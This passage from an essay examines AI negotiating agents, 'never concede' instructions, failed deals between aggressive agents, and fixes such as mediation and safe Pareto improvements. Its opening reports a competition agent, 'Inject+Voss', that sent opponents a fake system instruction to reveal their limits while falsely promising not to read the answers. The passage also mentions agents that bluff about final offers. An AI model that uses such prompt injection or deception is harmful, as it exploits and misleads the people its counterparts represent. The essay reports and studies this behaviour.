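"Inject+Voss" claimed a lot of value by finding out the other side's limit. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. When an opponent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. Holding out is much safer for a negotiator who knows how far the other side can go. A person would probably have noticed the trick. The opposing agents were also among the least satisfied in the competition,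 which counted against Inject+Voss in the final ranking.

These results are only correlations, because entrants chose how warm or dominant to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. The ranking also rewarded agents for leaving counterparts satisfied, which wouldn't matter to a seller in a one-off sale who cares only about the price. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however rudely the other side behaves. A ruthless agent might therefore do better against a tenant who urgently needs a home than it did against other contestants' agents.

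### When both sides are aggressive

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) tested what happens when two hard negotiators meet, which the evidence above doesn't show directly. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, they gave orders to both sides. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and they had up to five rounds to divide a stretch of road between the two groups. Each round, both agents claimed a share. They had a deal as soon as the claims added up to no more than the whole road.

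Zhou and colleagues told some agents to bargain aggressively for as much road as possible, and told others to find a division fair to both groups. They ran 270 trials with each combination, all using Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small language model.

| Objectives | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both fair | 99.6% |
| Self-driving cars fair, human drivers aggressive | 85% |
| Human drivers fair, self-driving cars aggressive | 63% |
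| Both aggressive | 31% |

The gap between the two middle rows may be due more to the wording of the instructions than to the vehicles. In the 63 per cent case, the aggressive agent was told to take as much as it could "even if this harms" the other group. In the 85 per cent case, the only harm mentioned in the instructions was a smaller share of the road for the other group.

This is the clearest evidence so far that telling both agents to be aggressive can prevent agreement when telling only one often would not. The agents failed to agree even though they had made no commitment and were free to lower their claims. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the two claims added up to 1.05 in the first round, so each side needed to give up only 2.5 per cent of the road. Instead, both became more confrontational, and by the fifth round their claims added up to 1.42.

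The failure rate makes the outcome sound worse than it was. If the agents could not agree, the rules divided the road in proportion to each group's traffic. Every round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10 per cent, so after five rounds the road was worth about 66 per cent of its original value. Both groups would have been better off agreeing to the same division at the start, so these failures were real breakdowns. But an agreement in the fifth round would have been worth no more in total than the fallback, so by then the two sides had no common reason to settle. They had lost about a third of the value to delay. The same stubbornness would do far more harm in a negotiation where failure leaves both sides with nothing, though the agents might also have more reason to give way.

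Zhou and colleagues also recorded what the agents said, separately from how much they claimed. When one agent pressed the other to change its position, the other pressed back 43 per cent of the time in trials that ended in agreement and 42 per cent in trials that did not. But the agent under pressure lowered its claim 52 per cent of the time in trials that ended in agreement, compared with 24 per cent in the others, so an agent could keep arguing while lowering its claim.

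Polite language was somewhat associated with success. An agent's acknowledgement of the other side's concerns was most often followed by another acknowledgement in the successful trials, and by pressure in the failed ones. But the agents' words and private notes expressed the same attitude in fewer than half of all turns. All of these patterns come from comparing negotiations after they had succeeded or failed, so they do not show that different wording would have saved a deal.

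Warmth may therefore have helped in the competition partly because agents with warm prompts were also more willing to make concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the prompts as a whole, so their results do not separate the effects of an agent's manner from those of its concessions.

### Refusing to concede at all

An aggressive language model may still concede. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) included a simple program that never concedes. The program was one of several reference agents in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests how well software represents people in disputes over things such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Liu ran each agent on 1,435 scenarios against the same opponent, which follows a fixed script.

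The table gives the value of the deals on a scale where 0 is the user's minimum and 1 is the best result an agent could get without violating its duties to her. A scenario without a deal counts as 0.

| Rule the program follows | Deals | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | 100% | −1.48 |
| Never concede | 3% | 0.02 |
| Concede in steps of 10% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Concede in steps of 30% | 18% | 0.10 |
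| Share evidence, appeal to a superior, ask the user when unsure | 82% | 0.70 |

The program that never conceded lost 97 per cent of its negotiations because the other side walked away. It still did much better than the one that accepted everything, which almost always signed deals below the user's minimum. The programs that conceded in fixed steps did only a little better. In this test, a receipt or an appeal to a superior raises the most the other side can pay. Presumably many scenarios had no acceptable deal until that happened, so being willing to compromise was not enough.

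The 97 per cent figure partly results from Liu's design, because the script ends the talks if, from the fifth turn onwards, the agent twice in a row demands far more than the other side could ever accept. "The Art of the Deal" is better evidence that AI negotiators will leave by choice, because its opponents were other entrants' agents, which had no such rule. We can't learn much from either case about an agent that refuses to move from a reasonable demand.

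Liu also tested 17 language models, all open-weight models that anyone can download rather than the leading commercial ones. Each was told never to go below a set minimum. Fifteen of them broke this rule in 6 per cent of episodes or fewer, while the other two, both very small, broke it in 13 and 26 per cent. An order to stick to a minimum therefore usually works, at least while the minimum stays the same. In some scenarios the user raised her minimum partway through, and 13 per cent of the agreements reached after that met only the old one.

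The models were much worse at keeping the minimum secret. Depending on the model, they revealed it to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes. Liu's scripted opponent then offers exactly that amount and refuses to go higher. Liu measured the damage for two models by adding a sentence to the agent's first message that stated the user's minimum. In comparable negotiations that still ended in a deal, the average value fell by about 0.3 on the scale in the table. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, by 18 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other.

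Schelling's buyer gained by revealing his limit to the seller because the bet had set that limit at a favourable price. These users had given their agents their true minimum, so revealing it gave the other side the whole surplus. That gives users one more reason to misstate their limits to their own software. Real opponents may take less of the surplus than Liu's script did, though, because current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

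### Facing a side that will not move

SovereignNegotiation-Bench also reverses the roles and has the other side pretend to be immovable. In some scenarios, a company's representative ignores all evidence and falsely claims that its offer is final and that nobody higher up can review it. The agent can always appeal to a superior.

The models made this appeal in 56 per cent of these episodes on average, with individual models ranging from 7 to 75 per cent. The appeal is a way around a hard negotiator, much like going over the head of Schelling's agent who lacks authority to pay more. An agent that doesn't try it may leave its user with a bad deal or none. Liu counted how often each model got the right outcome without breaching its main duties to the user, which included accepting no less than her minimum and keeping her secrets. The models averaged 38 per cent against a cooperative opponent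 and 29 per cent against a stonewalling one.

In a different set of scenarios, the other side invented a law or company policy that capped what it could pay, but otherwise made concessions as usual. This had no measurable effect on the models' success rate, although the success rate doesn't measure whether they settled for less money. The stonewalling representative did more harm, probably because it backed up its words by refusing to respond to evidence.

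Stricter instructions did not solve the problem either. Liu tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, with a prompting method designed to make agents more loyal. The agent breached its duties less often, but the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent, and its success rate fell by 7 points. An agent can avoid bad deals by accepting very few deals, and a user who sees only that it never broke her rules might think it had done well.

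### Would a sacred value have the same effect?

None of these experiments told an agent that something was sacred. The closest is probably Liu's use of absolute prohibitions. In about half of the situations, the user forbade the agent to mention a particular sensitive fact, and other facts were sensitive too. The models revealed at least one sensitive fact in 3 to 33 per cent of episodes. But the prohibitions only covered disclosure, and nobody offered payment for breaking them.

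The aggressive driving agents bargained over a single quantity, so they had nothing else to trade. In the competition's rental and employment exercises, agents could trade one issue for another, and a dominant agent could do this as freely as a warm one. Among the warm agents, the more dominant ones created less total value, which may mean that pressing hard interferes with such trades. An agent told never to give up a burial ground or a piano could be warm and flexible about everything else and still refuse the one trade the other side needs.

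## Could hard instructions make many AI-mediated disputes break down, and what would prevent it?

If most people bargained through AI and told it never to concede, many disputes might end without the settlement that both sides would have accepted. For that to happen, six things would have to be true:

1. AI negotiators handle a large share of disputes.
2. Telling one never to concede costs the user almost nothing.
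3. The user can make the instruction credible to the other side.
4. Users expect to gain from it.
5. Opponents respond with hard instructions of their own.
6. Neither side relents before the deal is lost.

The first premise is partly true of business. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to handle supplier deals at scale. But these are routine commercial deals, and the argument depends on both sides using an AI, whereas many suppliers presumably still negotiate for themselves.

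Private users may be less willing to hand over control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, and the same language model helped in a different way each time. As an adviser, it recommended a move that the user could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the user had planned. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the user could not veto it. Asked which they would want next time, 44 per cent chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted no AI.

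About four in five therefore wanted to make the final decision themselves. If people on both sides of a dispute chose delegates independently at that rate, two delegates would meet in fewer than 4 per cent of disputes. This is only a rough guide, because the players had nothing to gain from binding themselves in advance. Someone facing a tedious argument over a deposit might choose differently, and a company can delegate thousands of disputes with one decision.

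The second premise is the safest. A sentence in a prompt serves the same purpose as Schelling's $5,000 bet, and most of the models Liu tested rarely went below the minimum they were given. The fourth premise also has some support, since many entrants in the negotiation competition expected a ruthless agent to win. Project Deal found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions, but the argument requires only that users expect a gain, at least until they learn otherwise from experience.

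There is less evidence for the last two premises. Zhou and colleagues' driving agents failed to agree far more often when both were aggressive, but the researchers assigned both sides their instructions, so neither side chose to be tough in response to the other. In theory, a principal who sees an unbreakable demand for 80 of 100 should accept the remaining 20. The third and fifth premises are therefore in tension, because an opponent has less reason to match a commitment the more visible and believable it is.

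Both can hold if each side commits before it sees what the other has done, as in the example where 36 per cent of disputes broke down. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this might happen between advanced AI systems. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

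### Reasons to doubt it

A private prompt is a poor commitment because the user can rewrite it in seconds, and the other side knows this. In Bester and Sákovics's model, the cost of changing a representative's orders limits how high a minimum is worth setting. If changing a prompt costs 1 per cent of the deal's value, the same arithmetic gives a highest useful minimum of 50.5 out of 100. The other side may also doubt that the instruction exists, since any AI can claim to have one.

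This is a good reason for users not to give hard instructions, but it does not prevent the damage if they give them anyway. An AI ordered never to concede will refuse whether or not the other side believes it has those orders. If the other side thinks the AI is bluffing and holds out, and the user does not find out until after the deadline, both sides lose the deal.

Repeated dealing should discourage intransigence between regular partners. Suppose a buyer can either take 80 from a supplier once, after which the supplier never deals with her again, or take 50 every time they trade. Taking 50 each time is worth more if the chance of each further deal exceeds 37.5 per cent. The incentive can reverse for a company that deals once each with thousands of customers. Cai and Cont noted that a seller who gives way to one customer can lead the rest to expect the same. Such a company therefore has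 a reason to hold firm, and it can use the same hard instruction in every negotiation.

AI negotiators might also find trades that people miss, which would leave less to fight over, but the evidence for this is modest. In Zhu and colleagues' adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created about a fifth more joint value than those that people devised alone. The differences in the other two kinds of game were not statistically significant. Cosentino and colleagues found that language models worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early, but did not reliably pair a concession with a gain on something they valued more. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but did not make the final agreements more efficient. Even a skilled AI negotiator cannot use a trade that its user has forbidden.

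The strongest objection is probably that users will intervene. Most of Zhu and colleagues' participants wanted to keep the power to do so, and they used it, often changing the AI's proposals towards cautious, even-looking swaps. This seems to have reduced their gains. In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI had captured about 54 per cent of the possible gains. Groups with access to the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, while those with the adviser or coach did little or no better. But the delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and waiting for the AI's advice used up part of each 60-second turn.

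Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act by itself but giving the user a short window to veto its moves. In a deadlock, this could save the deal. But the other side would also learn that the user can still give way, so a user who wants her AI's refusals to be final has a reason to turn the veto window off.

### What would make an AI's commitment verifiable?

The other side would need much more than a screenshot of a prompt to rely on an AI's refusal. It would have to confirm what the instruction is, that the negotiating AI is running under it, and that the AI will obey it. It would also have to know that the user cannot replace the AI or sign a deal herself before the deadline.

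A third party whom both sides trust could run the AI and show each side the instructions. The user would still be free to settle herself, but she could limit that freedom by depositing money that she would forfeit if she accepted less than her stated minimum. The deposit would have to exceed what she would gain by giving way, as with Schelling's bet. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), expects advanced AIs to have further options, such as additional training that changes an AI's goals, or tools that inspect a model's internal workings to confirm a commitment.

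Verification prevents a clash if the second side can confirm the first side's commitment before making its own, though the first side then takes the larger share. If checking takes an hour, two sides that commit within an hour of each other will still clash. Faster checking shortens that window, but it also increases the reward for rushing to commit.

An AI can also choose not to learn what the other side has committed to. In DiGiovanni's model, Alice may avoid learning about Bob's commitments until she can make a more sophisticated commitment of her own. Bob then cannot influence her by committing to a high demand, because she would not see it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Bob may be doing the same.

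Even perfect verification would show only that an AI will refuse, not whether the user's reason is sincere. The sister who pretends the piano is sacred could bind her AI as firmly as someone who means it. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that AI negotiators could build trust by making commitments based on their values, but lists agents that falsely claim principled commitments as an open research problem.

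### Commitments that depend on the other side's

An AI that can read its opponent's instructions can make a conditional commitment instead of demanding a fixed share or giving way to whoever commits first. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it will take no less than half, and will fight if Bob insists on more than half.

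If Bob uses the same program as Alice, neither program can prove that the other would accept nothing, so they can settle at half each. If Bob's program always gives in, Alice takes everything. If Bob has already locked in a demand for 60 per cent, the talks fail. The arrangement prevents clashes between users of similar programs and gives Bob a reason not to lock in 60 per cent, provided he can read Alice's program first. It doesn't help someone whose opponent is already bound to an incompatible demand.

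One side can adopt such a program alone, but it has its full effect only if the other side can read it. The obvious way to exploit it is to find people whose AI always compromises, as Alice's does. "Half" is easy to define when two sides are dividing 100, but when they are dividing an estate, they can argue over what the piano is worth.

DiGiovanni's model has two agents and treats every commitment as fully credible. It leaves out private information, reputations and the choices of the companies that train the AIs. The model is meant to study how powerful AIs might avoid catastrophic conflict, and these simplifications matter less for that purpose than for a dispute between two people whose AIs have hidden prompts. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so they may clash simply because they misjudged each other.

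### Making failure less costly without inviting it

A mediator could help when two AIs have incompatible orders. If both told it their minimums in confidence, it could warn them that 70 and 40 add up to more than the 100 available, and they could go back to their users without revealing their minimums to each other. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) proposes a pipeline of language models for the stage before mediation between people. Both sides must trust the mediator, and either can exploit it by overstating its own minimum. If the mediator evenly splits what remains after both reported minimums are met, each extra 10 that a user claims gets her 5 more, until the two claims total more than 100.

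The prospect of mediation can also make both sides worse off by changing how they bargain beforehand. If a clash in the 80–20 game now goes to a mediator, but delay and fees use up half the value, each side is left with 25. Committing is then better whatever the opponent does. It brings 25 rather than 20 against a committed opponent, and it is also better against a flexible one. Both sides therefore always commit, every dispute goes to the mediator, and each side gets 25, less than the 32 it could expect without mediation. Each would have expected 41 if both had kept committing only 60 per cent of the time.

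Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, suggest that the two principals agree to make a clash less harmful but tell their representatives to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. This is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" because nobody ends up worse off whatever the representatives would have done, provided that they treat the new situation like the old one.

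In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. By default, each country raises an army, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. Under the joint instruction, neither raises an army, and each commission must treat a clash of demands as worth −3 to its country, although it is really worth 1.

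| What the two commissions do | Value to each country by default | Value under the joint instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Both refrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes the demand a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. The joint instruction would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments only need to believe that the commissions would play the two games the same way. They do not need to know these odds or agree on who should get the desert.

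Both countries must adopt the instruction, each on condition that the other does, and it must be public and binding. Otherwise Aliceland could still raise an army and attack an unarmed neighbour, which would be worth 5 to Aliceland and −5 to Bobbesia. Aliceland could also cheat more subtly by secretly telling its commission that a clash is harmless, so that the commission always makes the demand. Bobbesia's commission still treats a clash as a war, so it will refrain once it expects the demand, and Aliceland will get 2 every time. With two AI negotiators, each side would have to verify both what the other's AI can demand and how bad it thinks a breakdown would be.

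The same temptation can affect demands made before the agreement. DiGiovanni discusses two possible tests for whether an AI is taking advantage in this way. Participation independence requires the AI to demand what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse. An AI that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50 had it known the other side would refuse, passes only the first test. It is unsettled which test a wary opponent would insist on.

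*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each side would choose such an arrangement for itself. In its model, players submit programs that can read each other and renegotiate after a clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' expectations of one another, each prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate at least until the player gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient deal. In the 80–20 game, that would give each side at least 20 after a clash, instead of nothing.

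The assumptions may be too generous. They require that a player not expect an opponent who refuses to take part to bargain harder because she is willing to take part. But an opponent might bargain harder if they know only that she uses such arrangements, and not how her program would respond to particular demands. A later post, summarized on the *Research* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, adds the worry that signals of aggressiveness could deter a side from taking part. The two sides may also prefer different safe improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over.

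Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, widen the options by letting the parties pay each other. In one of their examples, each side loses 9 in a head-on clash by default. With side payments and a binding joint agreement, the loss falls to 2, every other result is at least as good for both sides, and the strategic choice keeps the same structure. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements considerably more common and larger. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also explain that the parties might not agree on a compromise because each may expect to win, and each has reason to claim that it expects to win even if it does not.

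Payments are poorly suited to disputes over sacred values, given how angrily absolutists reacted to offers of money. DiGiovanni's example of simulated conflict might work better. If bargaining fails, the two sides honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Two communities might each be too sure of winning a war to toss a coin for a burial ground, but they could still accept a simulation if both thought it accurate. However, the losing community would have to give up the burial ground without having fought for it, and may well refuse.

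### Asking users for priorities and reasons

An AI negotiator could avoid some of these problems by asking users how much they care about each issue, and why, instead of asking for a position. In the estate example, the siblings are dividing 100 in cash and a piano worth 20 to the sister and 30 to her brother. The sister could get 70 instead of 65 by declaring the piano sacred, but she would risk getting no deal.

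If the AI accepts only finite values, exaggeration is less useful to her. If she says the piano is worth 40, the negotiators give it to her and charge her for it. She ends up with the piano and 30 in cash, worth 50 to her in total, instead of the 65 she would get by telling the truth. Her brother can still profit by pretending that the piano is worth only slightly more than 20 to him, since he would then keep it and get about 40 in cash, leaving her with 60. Lying can therefore shift the terms, and if both siblings lie, the piano may go to the one who values it less, but they still reach a deal as long as the negotiators split the reported gains.

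A provider can introduce such questions without anyone else's consent, although the brother's AI may still have a hard instruction. The method does not work for someone who sincerely refuses to put a value on the piano. Asking for her reasons may help her more than asking for numbers. A long loan might satisfy her if she wants the piano because her daughter is learning to play, but only the piano will satisfy her if she wants it because her mother promised it to her.

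Current AI may be bad at telling these cases apart. In *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, a graduate-level MIT study of simulated negotiations, Chen (2025) found that bots excelled at trading ordinary interests but struggled with beliefs and values, where they tended to oversimplify moral reasoning or obscure cultural considerations. Chen recommends having people validate the AI's work in such negotiations and adding technical safeguards for important values.

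If the AI checks its understanding with the user before the talks begin, it can correct a mistake without showing the other side any weakness. If it has to consult her during the talks, the other side can hold out for a concession. But a user cannot always foresee the offer that would change her mind, so relying only on an early check would lose some good deals.

### Rules set by developers

Developers could also restrict the instructions users can give. But allowing hard instructions only for moral values would encourage users to call ordinary preferences sacred, as Dube's limit on guardrails implies.

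A developer could instead forbid all irrevocable instructions. If only one company did so, its customers would be at a disadvantage against opponents who could commit. Customers who noticed would move to a rival, so the rule would probably need to cover the whole industry. Even then, a user could get around it by running her own software or by putting down a deposit with someone else.

A less drastic option would be to allow hard instructions but make them expire. The AI would refuse as ordered, report any substantial offer it had turned down, and ask the user to renew the order after a set time. A user who meant the instruction could renew it every time, while one who had only wanted leverage could settle. A stubborn user could exploit this by renewing until the other side gave up, and two stubborn users might still lose much of the deal's value to delay. But neither would lose a deal merely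 because she had forgotten what she told her AI.

It is also unclear how readily today's models would help a user make a commitment that she cannot undo. DiGiovanni's agenda includes tests of whether they endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. DiGiovanni also warns that rules can backfire. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own values without human approval could stop it adopting a safe improvement when no human is available to approve it. This example concerns conflicts between far more powerful systems, but an AI negotiator with a rigid rule against softening its user's instructions could fail in a similar way if the deadline falls while she is asleep.
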